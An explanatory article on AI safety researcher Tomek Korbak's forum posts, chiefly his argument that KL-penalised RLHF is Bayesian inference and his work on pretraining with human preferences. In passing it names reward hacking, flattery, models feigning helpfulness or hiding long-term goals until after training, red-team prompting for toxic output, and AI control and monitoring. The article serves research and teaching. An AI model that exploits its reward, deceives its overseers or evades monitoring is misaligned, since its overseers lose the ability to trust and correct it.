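# Tomek Korbak's LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts on his alignment research

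## Korbak's forum posts and the ideas they rely on

Tomek Korbak is an AI safety researcher who has worked mainly on language models (LMs), the systems behind chatbots, and on how to make them write what people want. Between May 2022 and March 2026, his name appeared on at least 18 posts on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and its companion, the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum carries technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most of the posts present papers Korbak co-wrote.

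A machine-learning paper has to persuade reviewers that a method works on today's models. Forum readers tend to ask what the method would mean for much more capable ones, and a post leaves room for guesses about this that a paper would have to cut. In their post on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues say they will draw more speculative conclusions than the paper did, and that most of these have some evidence behind them but nothing conclusive. Posting is also faster than conference publication. Korbak, Perez and Buckley made the argument of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* public on 23 May 2022 and posted the forum version two days later. Commenters were disputing its premises well before the paper came out in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

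Korbak did his PhD at the University of Sussex with Chris Buckley and Anil Seth, according to *Tomek Korbak*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He also spent time at New York University with Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho. He worked with Perez and Bowman at FAR.AI, a research organisation, too, according to its profile *Tomek Korbak*. He then worked at Anthropic, where he trained models for honesty, at the UK AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI, where he worked on monitoring AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in autumn 2026. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR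 was his job (quoted in Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

### The posts

The table is based on Korbak's LessWrong profile as of 23 March 2026. Points are the net result of readers' votes, so they measure interest and approval more than correctness. The newest posts had been up for only weeks, so they had less time to collect points. The table lists co-authors for the four posts that contain most of his ideas about training.

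| Date | Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2022 | RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference (paper with Ethan Perez and Chris Buckley) | 115 | 17 |
| 21 Feb 2023 | Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences (paper with Kejian Shi, Angelica Chen, Rasika Bhalerao, Chris Buckley, Jason Phang, Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez) | 135 | 20 |
| 30 Mar 2023 | Imitation Learning from Language Feedback (two papers, with Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen, Jon Ander Campos, Jun Shern Chan, Sam Bowman, Kyunghyun Cho and Ethan Perez) | 71 | 3 |
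| 4 Sep 2023 | Paper: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs | 111 | 17 |
| 23 Sep 2023 | Paper: LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A" (with Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann, Mikita Balesni, Asa Cooper Stickland and Owain Evans) | 125 | 74 |
| 24 Oct 2023 | Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models | 66 | 0 |
| 25 Oct 2023 | Compositional preference models for aligning LMs | 18 | 2 |
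| 21 Oct 2024 | Automation collapse | 72 | 9 |
| 24 Jan 2025 | Eliciting bad contexts | 37 | 9 |
| 30 Jan 2025 | A sketch of an AI control safety case | 61 | 0 |
| 14 Apr 2025 | How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents? | 29 | 1 |
| 15 Jul 2025 | Chain of Thought Monitorability | 167 | 32 |
| 1 Aug 2025 | The Alignment Project by UK AISI | 29 | 0 |
| 1 Aug 2025 | Research Areas in AI Control | 25 | 0 |
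| 4 Aug 2025 | If you can generate obfuscated chain-of-thought, can you monitor it? | 36 | 6 |
| 11 Sep 2025 | Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning | 68 | 19 |
| 25 Feb 2026 | Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior | 26 | 0 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought | 74 | 9 |

The four posts with named co-authors are different kinds of writing, so readers should weigh them differently. Korbak's *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* (2022) is an argued essay. It offers a different account of why a training method already used by many laboratories works, and ends with the question of whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for aligning LMs at all. The pretraining post summarizes experiments and adds conjectures about safety. Scheurer, Korbak and colleagues' *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* (2023)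 covers two papers, and its lead author, Scheurer, is the first author of one of them. It also includes thoughts on safety that go beyond the experiments. Berglund, Tong and colleagues' *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* (2023) only reproduces the paper's introduction, but it drew 74 comments, more than twice as many as any other post on the list.

Two smaller posts from October 2023 address similar concerns. The sycophancy post is about models repeating a user's opinions back to them, which the pretraining post had listed among the failures of plain text prediction. The post on compositional preference models proposes judging a response attribute by attribute, and Korbak explained to a commenter that the attribute scores are added up to give a total score.

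From October 2024 the posts turn mostly to safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), control (keeping a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned) and monitoring what models do and how they reason. The highest-scoring post on the list, with 167 points, is the July 2025 one on whether overseers can keep reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter after the dismissals, that they started the position paper the post is based on.

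### Probabilities over texts, and scores for them

Korbak's essay starts by treating a language model as a probability distribution over texts. The model assigns every possible text x a probability π(x) and writes by drawing a text at random according to those probabilities. Real models generate one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so Korbak can discuss whole texts directly.

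Suppose a toy language model can write only three texts: "The soup was lovely", with probability 0.5; "The soup was cold", with probability 0.25; and an insult to the cook, also with probability 0.25. It learned these probabilities in pretraining, the long first training run on a large body of text, and they reflect how often people write such things. If the model is run a hundred times, it will produce about 25 insults.

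A reward model scores a text by how well it meets some human preference. It can be a simple rule, as in one of the pretraining experiments, where Korbak and colleagues scored Python code by counting violations of the standard style guide. More often it is a second neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts, and developers train the reward model to predict which text a person would prefer. They then finetune the LM, which means adjusting it in a shorter second round of training. The LM writes texts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

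Suppose the reward model gives "The soup was lovely" a score of 1, the remark about cold soup 0.9 and the insult 0. The pretrained toy model then scores 0.725 on average. The highest possible average is 1, and the only way to get it is to write "The soup was lovely" every time. Such a model never writes the insult, but it also never makes the true and useful remark about cold soup, which scores only 0.1 less. Korbak calls this distribution collapse. In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

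The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all texts. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Take a finetuned toy model that has dropped the insult and kept the two soup remarks in their old ratio, so that they now have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. With logarithms to base 2, its divergence from the pretrained model is log(4/3), about 0.42 bits. The collapsed model, with everything on the lovely soup, stands a full bit away.

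The order of the arguments matters because the divergence becomes infinite in both cases if the pretrained model comes first and the finetuned one second, since the pretrained model sometimes writes an insult and the finetuned one never does. The KL penalty in RLHF puts the finetuned model first, so it is large when the finetuned model writes texts that the pretrained model would hardly ever have written, but fairly small when the finetuned model only stops writing some texts.

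The other two terms, prior and posterior, come from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution before some evidence arrives, and the posterior is the distribution updated on that evidence. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior probability by the probability of the evidence in that case, then rescale the results so that they total 1. In the toy example, the pretrained model is the prior and the evidence is that the text is inoffensive. Both soup remarks are certain to pass and the insult is certain to fail, so the posterior probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These match the finetuned model that was 0.42 bits from the pretrained one. Evidence can also be uncertain. If a classifier gave the insult a one-in-ten chance of being acceptable banter, its posterior probability would be about 3 per cent. Korbak's essay argues that RLHF with a KL penalty is an approximate update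 of this sort, with the pretrained model as prior and the reward as evidence.

### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is the question of whether a training objective expresses what people want. The pretraining objective doesn't, because it rewards imitating human text, and much of what people write is false, rude or broken. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks an LM to continue buggy code. The most likely continuation is more buggy code, so a good predictor produces it, and that output is correct by the standard of the training objective. Better prediction doesn't fix this and can make it worse, because a better imitator also imitates the flaws more faithfully.

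Inner alignment concerns what a model learns even when the objective is sound. A game-playing system that earned its rewards by running to the right to reach a goal may have learned to reach the goal or only to run right, and either would explain its behavior in training. Inner and outer alignment are easy to confuse. The first version of the language-feedback post cited research on inner alignment to support a point about outer alignment. After a reader objected, one of the authors conceded the point and corrected the text.

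### Predictors instead of agents

Pretraining produces a system that continues text as text usually continues. On the predictive-model view, an LM estimates what text would turn up in the world given the text so far, and has no goal that it pursues through its output. It will continue a prompt that looks like the first page of a pharmacology textbook with more textbook, and one that looks like a drunken quarrel with more quarrel.

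In early 2023, Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton turned this view into a safety proposal called conditioning predictive models. The user gets help from a powerful predictor by choosing a condition, which is an observation the predictor should treat as given. The condition is meant to make a capable, well-meaning human the likely author of the text. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of the same series, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from training a model to copy particular people. A copy has no clear reason to exceed the people it copies. A predictor might anticipate the work of people more capable than any in its training data if the condition implies that such people exist, although it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do.

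A prompt is the simplest way to set a condition. If an observation is too long to fit in a prompt, Hubinger and colleagues suggest finetuning on it. Some conditions are indirect, such as "a text that meets the following criteria", and a reward could define those criteria. Here their argument draws on Korbak's essay. If RLHF with a KL penalty is a Bayesian update, the resulting model should still be a predictor, only with a narrower condition.

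Several forum writers thought such a system would be safer than an agent trained by reward, though others disagreed. The main worry about reward is that a model trained to maximise an imperfect score will exploit the score's errors. In mild cases, the model flatters people. Scheurer, Korbak and colleagues also mention the extreme case of a model that breaks into a data centre to set its own reward higher. Asking a predictor for text of the kind people rate as good does not push it towards the highest possible score, because ordinary good text satisfies the request.

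In the comments under his essay, Korbak suggested a further reason, which is that text on the web may already be roughly in line with human preferences, so alignment only needs to change that distribution a little. A reward model would then have to be reliable only on text resembling what people write, which is far easier than being reliable on everything a machine could produce. The argument depends heavily on this suggestion, which he qualified with a "maybe". The web also contains plenty of text that nobody would want a powerful system to act on.

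Hubinger and colleagues, who made the proposal, listed further ways for it to go wrong. A reward for helpfulness fits the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" as well as it fits "this is a very helpful AI". As machines write more of the web, a predictor may also conclude that an AI wrote the text it is given, and continue as a malicious AI would. Scheurer, Korbak and colleagues repeat some of the proposal's remedies, including removing machine-written text from the training data and asking only for predictions about the past. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is very hard to know whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF.

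A commenter on the essay objected that future systems would probably act over many steps, querying search engines or talking with people, and should then choose the best action rather than sample from a range of plausible ones. Korbak largely agreed. He thought the disagreement was about whether an LM should be a decision-maker in the world or a model of some distribution over texts. His case for staying close to human writing was strongest for the second kind, a system that people consult for knowledge and common-sense reasoning. His later work at OpenAI was on monitoring agents, which are decision-makers.

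## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

The May 2022 essay starts with reinforcement learning (RL) that maximises average reward with no KL penalty. As in the soup example, the best possible model then writes only the top-scoring text, or only the texts that tie for the top score. Korbak cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for anything else. The model could have earned the full reward with varied sentences about Paris, but it produced a narrow range of outputs that repeated the word as often as possible, although extra mentions earned nothing.

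The Paris example differs slightly from the argument it illustrates. In the example, varied and monotonous sets of sentences earn the same reward, so the objective allows the model to become monotonous but doesn't require it. When one text scores higher than all others, the model can maximize its reward only by collapsing onto that text. Korbak stresses that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would help, because the optimal model would still produce only one text.

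### From the penalty to the posterior

RLHF adds the KL penalty to the objective:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π0).

Here π is the model in training, π0 is the pretrained model, and E is the average over texts generated by π. The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given distance from π0. We can include the penalty in the reward, which then becomes r(x) + β[log π0(x) − log π(x)]. The added terms favour texts that are more likely under π0 than under π. But this reward changes whenever the model changes, which is unusual for RL and part of why Korbak looked for another description.

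His alternative starts from a target distribution:

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

To get it, multiply each text's pretrained probability by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities total 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log π*(x) − β log π0(x) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the π0 terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

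The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and any change to π that raises J reduces its divergence from π*. The penalty instead measures π's divergence from the pretrained model.

If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would find the text acceptable, then exp(r(x)) is that probability. It serves as the likelihood, and π* is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled, as in Bayes' rule. A smaller β is equivalent to more evidence. If β is 0.1, for example, the formula raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all approved the text.

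Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text, and the network may not be able to represent π* exactly. Variational inference is a standard statistical method for this kind of problem. It searches a family of distributions that are easy to work with for the one closest to the posterior. In RLHF, the family is every distribution the network can represent, and training is the search.

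*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with discussing the equivalence but notes that it was already known from work on control as inference, which treats decision-making as probabilistic inference. The paper also proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, so it applies to more than single texts.

### When the penalty prevents collapse

Suppose a model can write three texts, with these prior probabilities and rewards:

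| Text | Prior | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.00000001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.9999 |

With β at 1, the optimal model still writes all three. A model that wrote only C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, so its J would be −0.30. The unchanged pretrained model has a J of 0.5, and the optimal model has a J of 0.77. With β at 0.1, the penalty for writing only C falls to 0.23, which raises that model's J to about 1.77. The optimal model's J is higher by only about 0.00001.

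So a policy can collapse almost totally despite a KL penalty, and the collapse at β = 0.1 is optimal under the objective. The degree of collapse depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β. A one-point reward advantage multiplies a text's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would have the same effect as cutting β to a tenth.

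A formal guarantee against collapse can therefore be true but of little use. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives nonzero probability to every action the reference model might take, and concludes that the trained model cannot collapse. In the table, text A keeps nonzero probability at β = 0.1, but a user would see it about once in 80 million samples.

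Two texts with equal rewards have the same probability ratio in the target distribution as in the pretrained model, whatever the value of β. With the "Paris" reward and a very small β, the target is therefore the pretrained model's distribution restricted to sentences about Paris. If a model trained with the penalty still repeated itself in this case, training would have failed to reach the target distribution.

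### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak separates two tasks that the RL description runs together. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means producing samples from it, or from something close. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a dialogue system must never swear, developers can set the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and rescale the rest, which leaves the relative odds of all clean texts unchanged. (The paper's formula for this has the 1 and the 0 the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

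Inference doesn't have to involve training either. In rejection sampling, the pretrained model writes a text and a filter keeps or discards it. For the table's β = 1 target, the filter would keep every C, 37 per cent of Bs and 14 per cent of As. About 29 per cent of all samples would survive, in exactly the proportions of the target. But generating the discarded samples takes extra compute every time the model is used, and the method is hopeless if only one text in a million is acceptable. Korbak suggests using such methods to try out a target before training a model towards it.

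Separating modelling from inference also distinguishes two kinds of failure. Developers may pick a target that misses what people want, or pick a good one and approximate it badly. When a reader asked which problem deserved more of the field's effort, Korbak leaned towards modelling, because researchers rarely write the target down, whereas inference is a generic problem on which he expected progress anyway.

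Later theory suggests that inference is harder to ignore. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an output valid or invalid. The ideal target is the pretrained model restricted to valid outputs, but a real network usually can't represent that exactly. The training objective then ranks the models the network can represent by their share of valid outputs multiplied by 1/β, minus their distance from the pretrained model. As β shrinks, the share of valid outputs dominates, so a model that always gives the same valid answer beats one that gives a thousand different answers and is occasionally wrong. Lowering β therefore brings the target closer to exact conditioning but pushes the trained model towards collapse.

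### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak's main argument against RL as a framework is what he calls a double dissociation. RL without divergence minimisation ruins the model, but divergence minimisation without RL works well, so he credits divergence minimisation for RLHF's success.

The evidence for the second half is Generative Distributional Control (GDC), a finetuning method from Khalifa and colleagues that, by Korbak's account, gets results comparable to KL-penalised RL. GDC also defines a target distribution, π*, but it minimises KL(π*, π), with the target first. This divergence averages over texts from the target, so it can't be rewritten as the expected reward of texts the model writes. Ordinary training on a dataset has the same form, with the dataset's distribution as the target.

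GDC does show that RL is not necessary. The claim that RL fails without a divergence term has held up less well. Jacob Hilton, who later co-wrote a study of reward-model exploitation with Leo Gao, pointed out in the comments that PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, can work without a KL term if tuned appropriately, because it already limits how fast the model changes. Korbak answered that such limits and early stopping are implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior. His reply is fair for short training runs, but it extends the thesis to almost any method that changes a model gradually, while the derivation covers only the explicit penalty.

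Many reasoning models are now trained with RL without the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to zero. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbs while the divergence from the starting model rises and then fluctuates, which Lambert considers healthy. Losing variety matters least on tasks like these, because a program checks the answers and the model usually has to find only one correct result.

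Korbak also acknowledged that the Bayesian account didn't explain why reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as researchers at Anthropic had found. He acknowledged, too, that it gave developers little help in choosing settings such as β. This limits what the account can replace, since the worked example depends entirely on the value of β.

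### The dispute in the comments

One commenter liked the distinction between modelling and inference but thought a model should often end up with no randomness. Another reader called him Paul, and he was probably Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. He argued that the best action isn't random and that the model should give the output that looks best given its beliefs. If users want ten different attempts at a problem, he suggested, developers can reward each attempt for succeeding where the previous ones failed. He considered staying close to web text a hack to use until people could specify what they wanted. He valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

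Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people may never be able to give good feedback on questions such as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimising for bad feedback. Staying close to the data is also the principled choice if the aim is a system that predicts the world well, because with the penalty, training on feedback produces a conditional version of the predictor.

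Korbak gave a similar defence. He suggested that web text might already be roughly aligned. He also argued that a perfect reward model is unrealistic, so the prior can help make up for the reward model's flaws. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

These are good reasons to keep a penalty when the reward is faulty. The essay also claims that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want the model to produce only the top-scoring text. Robert Kirk, the commenter who had raised the case of agents acting over many steps, challenged this claim. Korbak had already conceded to him that a single best action in each situation is arguably what one wants from an agent, and had based his argument on systems that people consult for knowledge.

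Kirk replied that the essay had never made this motivation clear. He said that collapse onto a bad output is bad and that early collapse stalls learning, but he saw no argument that collapse onto the best output is a problem. If diversity matters, he argued, it should be in the objective. He regarded the KL penalty as an optimisation trick and considered it an empirical question whether people had wanted the Bayesian posterior all along.

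A footnote in the paper gives a partial answer. A full distribution captures the model's uncertainty, which helps when the stakes are high. The single most likely output is also often poor, and sampling many answers and taking the most common one can do better. Both points favour keeping a distribution while the system works out an answer, but they don't show that a user who asks for the shortest route through a maze, another reader's example, should sometimes get the second shortest. Kirk's objection holds for questions like that one but is weaker for advice or fiction, where many answers are good and a reward model's ranking of them is mostly noise.

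### A foundation for conditioning predictive models

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses Korbak's result to argue that a predictive model could remain one after RLHF with a KL penalty. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Because rewards act as log-probabilities in the formula, they suggest that developers ask people how likely an output is to have some property and use the logarithm of the answer as the reward. Failing that, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the update can go.

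As with the AI that only pretends to be helpful, though, developers may not know which condition a reward has selected. A reward for images that contain a cat corresponds to a clear condition. A reward for images that people rate as beautiful could select a more beautiful world, the taste of one particular rater, or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. The formula for π* gives each text exactly one probability, but it doesn't determine which of these conditions the reward has selected. All three may fit the outputs scored in training and differ only on later prompts.

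Hubinger and colleagues also saw warning signs in practice. Gao's study found that, at a given KL distance, models trained with an explicit penalty score higher on the reward model than models stopped early, but achieve no more true reward. Hubinger and colleagues inferred that explicit and implicit penalties probably work about equally well, but doubted that the formal result extends to implicit penalties. RLHF models also lose variety in ways the theoretical limit doesn't predict, which suggested to them that there could be other, more worrying departures from it. The loss of variety itself didn't worry them much, since pretrained models waste some probability on things no human would ever say.

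A reader of their post suspected that the KL penalties used in practice are far too weak to match a proper Bayesian update, and that training might resemble seeing each example 50 times. With log-probability rewards, a β of 1/50 has this effect. The result would still be a posterior, but one based on more evidence than anyone has.

### What later work found

Recent experiments mostly support the view that the penalty slows collapse but lowers accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL term, the variety of outputs keeps falling. With one, a reasonably capable base model keeps some of its variety but reaches lower accuracy in training, and a weak base model may struggle to learn. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty delayed the breakdown of training on mathematical reasoning but left accuracy substantially lower.

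*ARMOR* (2026) measures the divergence in both directions. Raising β sharply reduces KL(π, π0), the quantity in the penalty, but KL(π0, π), which is more sensitive to texts the model has stopped producing, falls much more slowly. KL(π, π0) can therefore be small even when the model has stopped using entire approaches to a problem.

One response is to change the reward term. Like Korbak, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward. It treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning, and proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. Common outcomes then earn less, and the model ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This puts diversity into the objective, as Kirk and probably Christiano had proposed, so the penalty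 only has to keep the model near its starting point.

The argument that the penalty guards against faulty rewards has also been challenged. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to exploit. A model can then shift a tiny amount of probability onto vastly overrated texts. The reward grows faster than the KL penalty, so average reward rises without limit while the outputs are no more useful than before. In terms of the derivation, Z becomes infinite and there is no posterior to approximate. The penalty does guard against errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Bounding the reward, as Hubinger and colleagues advised, rules out the infinite case, but a model can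 still exploit errors within the bounds.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, presented at the UAI conference in 2025, argues that a KL constraint can't reliably control an advanced RL agent when the prior, the base model, is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, it is uncertain what the trusted person would do, so the predictor has to give some probability to many actions, including bad ones, and the penalty for taking them is small. Korbak hoped that human text would make up for a poor reward model. If this argument is right, human text helps least in situations unlike anything people have written about, where a very capable agent might end up.

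Many developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero for simplicity and cites three other recent papers that do the same. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without it. In his team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. Checkable answers are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens one reason for having a penalty. In long agent runs, the more pressing problem is often that the model being updated drifts from the copy that generated its training data, and newer methods limit that drift instead.

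Without the penalty, Korbak's identity does not describe the training. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that RL on a model's own outputs tends to reach solutions closer to the starting model than other high-reward solutions are. This finding does not establish whether the trained model is still the original predictor conditioned on something.

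## Training on human feedback without reinforcement learning

Two posts from early 2023 describe ways to use human feedback without RL. Both ways train the model by ordinary next-token prediction, which leaves less doubt about whether it is still a predictor afterwards. Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) uses preference scores in the first training run. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) finetunes a model on improved versions of its own answers.

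### Labelling the pretraining data

The obvious way to stop a model imitating bad text is to delete the bad text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* gives reasons not to: heavy filtering makes models less capable, and a narrower diet of text can make them less robust and more socially biased. Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from bad text without imitating it in use. They compared standard pretraining with five alternatives, all of which rely on a reward model to score the training text:

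- Filtering drops the documents with the lowest average scores. On the team's settings, it kept the best quarter and went through them four times.
- Conditional training keeps everything and labels each sentence as good or bad.
- Unlikelihood training makes high-scoring sentences more probable and the words of low-scoring sentences less so.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's influence on training by exp(R/β), where R is its score.
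- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the score to expect at that point.

Conditional training did best overall. In the toxicity experiment, a program splits each document into sentences, and a classifier estimates the probability that each one is toxic. The program puts a good tag before sentences with a probability below about 0.00056 and a bad tag before the rest. In a restaurant review, "The soup was lovely" might get a good tag, while an insult to the cook might get a bad one. The model trains on the tagged text in the usual way and learns which kinds of sentences tend to follow each tag. To generate text, developers start with the good tag and set the model's probability of writing either tag to zero.

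The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal data such as email addresses, and following the Python style guide. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained one, and the latter was still falling when training ended. On a set of language-understanding tests, the two models scored 72.1 and 71.4 respectively. In coding, however, conditional training somewhat reduced the ability to solve programming problems, and filtering did better.

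The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the model's output. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining can make a model produce text that a given classifier scores well, but not that the classifier's scores match what people find offensive.

Reward-weighted regression did poorly, which is a little surprising because it would ideally produce the posterior described in Korbak's essay, with web text as the prior. The choice of β may explain the poor result. Toxicity rewards run from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so a certainly toxic sentence still had 37 per cent as much influence as a clean one.

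Korbak and colleagues also attacked their models by having InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts likely to draw out bad text. They gave it the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still did better on toxicity and personal data than the standard models had after one. The worst prompts found for the standard model gave an average toxicity of 0.96, against 0.16 for conditional training. On Python style, the conditional model did worse, with its worst prompt scoring 0.71 against 0.41 for the standard model. Scores kept rising through all ten rounds for every method, so a more persistent attacker would probably have drawn out worse text.

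### Does feedback have to come early?

The team then took standard models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and used feedback only for the remainder. On personal data, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. To explain such gaps, the post proposes a "Fresh Start Hypothesis" that good behaviour is easier to learn than bad behaviour is to forget, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this isn't strong.

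The comparison favored finetuning in one way, since developers normally use far less than a tenth of the training budget for it. But the models that got feedback earlier also got more of it. Comparing feedback in the first half of training with feedback in the second, for example, would have separated the effect of timing from that of quantity. The late starters also had to learn what the tags meant, and the paper reports a notable drop in both alignment and capabilities over the first 100 million tokens after the tags appeared. Those tokens made up almost a third of the training with feedback for models that got it only in the last tenth.

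All of this finetuning was supervised, so the models learned from a fixed set of texts. The team also tried RL with a KL penalty, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised finetuning. The experiments therefore don't show that PHF beats a well-tuned RLHF system. According to the post, PHF would probably need more data than RLHF to produce something like ChatGPT, but it could be used to reduce the amount of RLHF needed.

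### Five arguments for safety

The post argues that conditional training should also be less likely to cause serious failures in more capable systems. It gives five reasons, which it treats as hypotheses.

The first is that the model doesn't maximise reward. The post compares conditional training to quantilization, or choosing at random from, say, the best 5 per cent of options instead of taking the single best. If 5 per cent of sentences have the good tag, a model that has learned the tags perfectly makes any opening sentence at most 20 times as likely as it was in the training data. A disastrous sentence that appears once in a billion in the data would appear at most once in 50 million in the model's output. This limit covers only one sentence, and the factors can multiply over a long text.

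Second, the model can still be understood as a predictor of web text, and the condition on its predictions is clearer than the one a reward selects in RLHF. Third, the model stays anchored to human writing, which, according to the post, should give catastrophic outcomes a very low probability as long as prompts resemble the training data.

The fourth reason is that the training data is fixed in advance, whereas an RLHF model learns from text it has written itself and so could in principle influence its own training. Finally, the objective of predicting the next token of tagged text is simple and short-sighted. The post suggests that this may make long-term goals less likely to develop, including goals that would lead a model to behave well in training only to act differently later.

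The experiments bear mainly on the first and third reasons. Conditional training somewhat reduced the variety of outputs but did not cause collapse. The attacks tested unusual prompts, but the harms were insults and leaked addresses, which are far from catastrophic. It is unclear whether the models would exploit a faulty scorer, because no independent judge checked their output. The method uses a fixed dataset, but nobody measured whether that makes a model safer. A model with 124 million parameters is too weak to provide useful evidence about hidden long-term goals.

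### What readers made of it

The first worry in the comments was that someone could use the bad tag to make the model write bad text. The team had tried this, and the models did tend to write toxic text. But the team had tagged only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences as good, so most text tagged bad was harmless. One reader suggested deleting the bad tag from the model before release. That would remove an easy way to request bad text, though the model would still have learned from the text tagged bad.

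Others asked about the cost of PHF, which requires scoring an entire training corpus and then pretraining from scratch, whereas finetuning is cheap to repeat. The team replied that a small, efficient reward model could do the scoring for a fraction of the cost of pretraining, and that the labels can be reused in later runs. One reader proposed developing the reward model through finetuning first and using PHF only for the final version. Another asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. The team wasn't sure, but thought the steady improvement with more data was weak evidence that they would.

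The most interesting objection was that a model whose representation of the world contains no toxicity might be unable to foresee toxic behaviour and avoid it. The commenter added a day later that this might rest on a misreading of the paper. The objection does apply to filtering, but a conditionally trained model still has to learn about toxic sentences to predict them after the bad tag. It remains unclear what kind of world the model represents when it generates text after the good tag, and whether its predictions there are still accurate.

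Roger Dearnaley took the idea much further in a November 2023 post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, which proposed separate tags for deceit, power-seeking and other behaviours. Before blocking the deceit tag, developers could check the probability the model gave it and treat that as a warning. The classifier would only need to recognise deceit by people in existing text, which is far easier than detecting a superintelligent AI's lies. Dearnaley accepted that the method probably wouldn't cover new kinds of misbehaviour invented by such an AI, and that skilled attackers could fool the classifiers.

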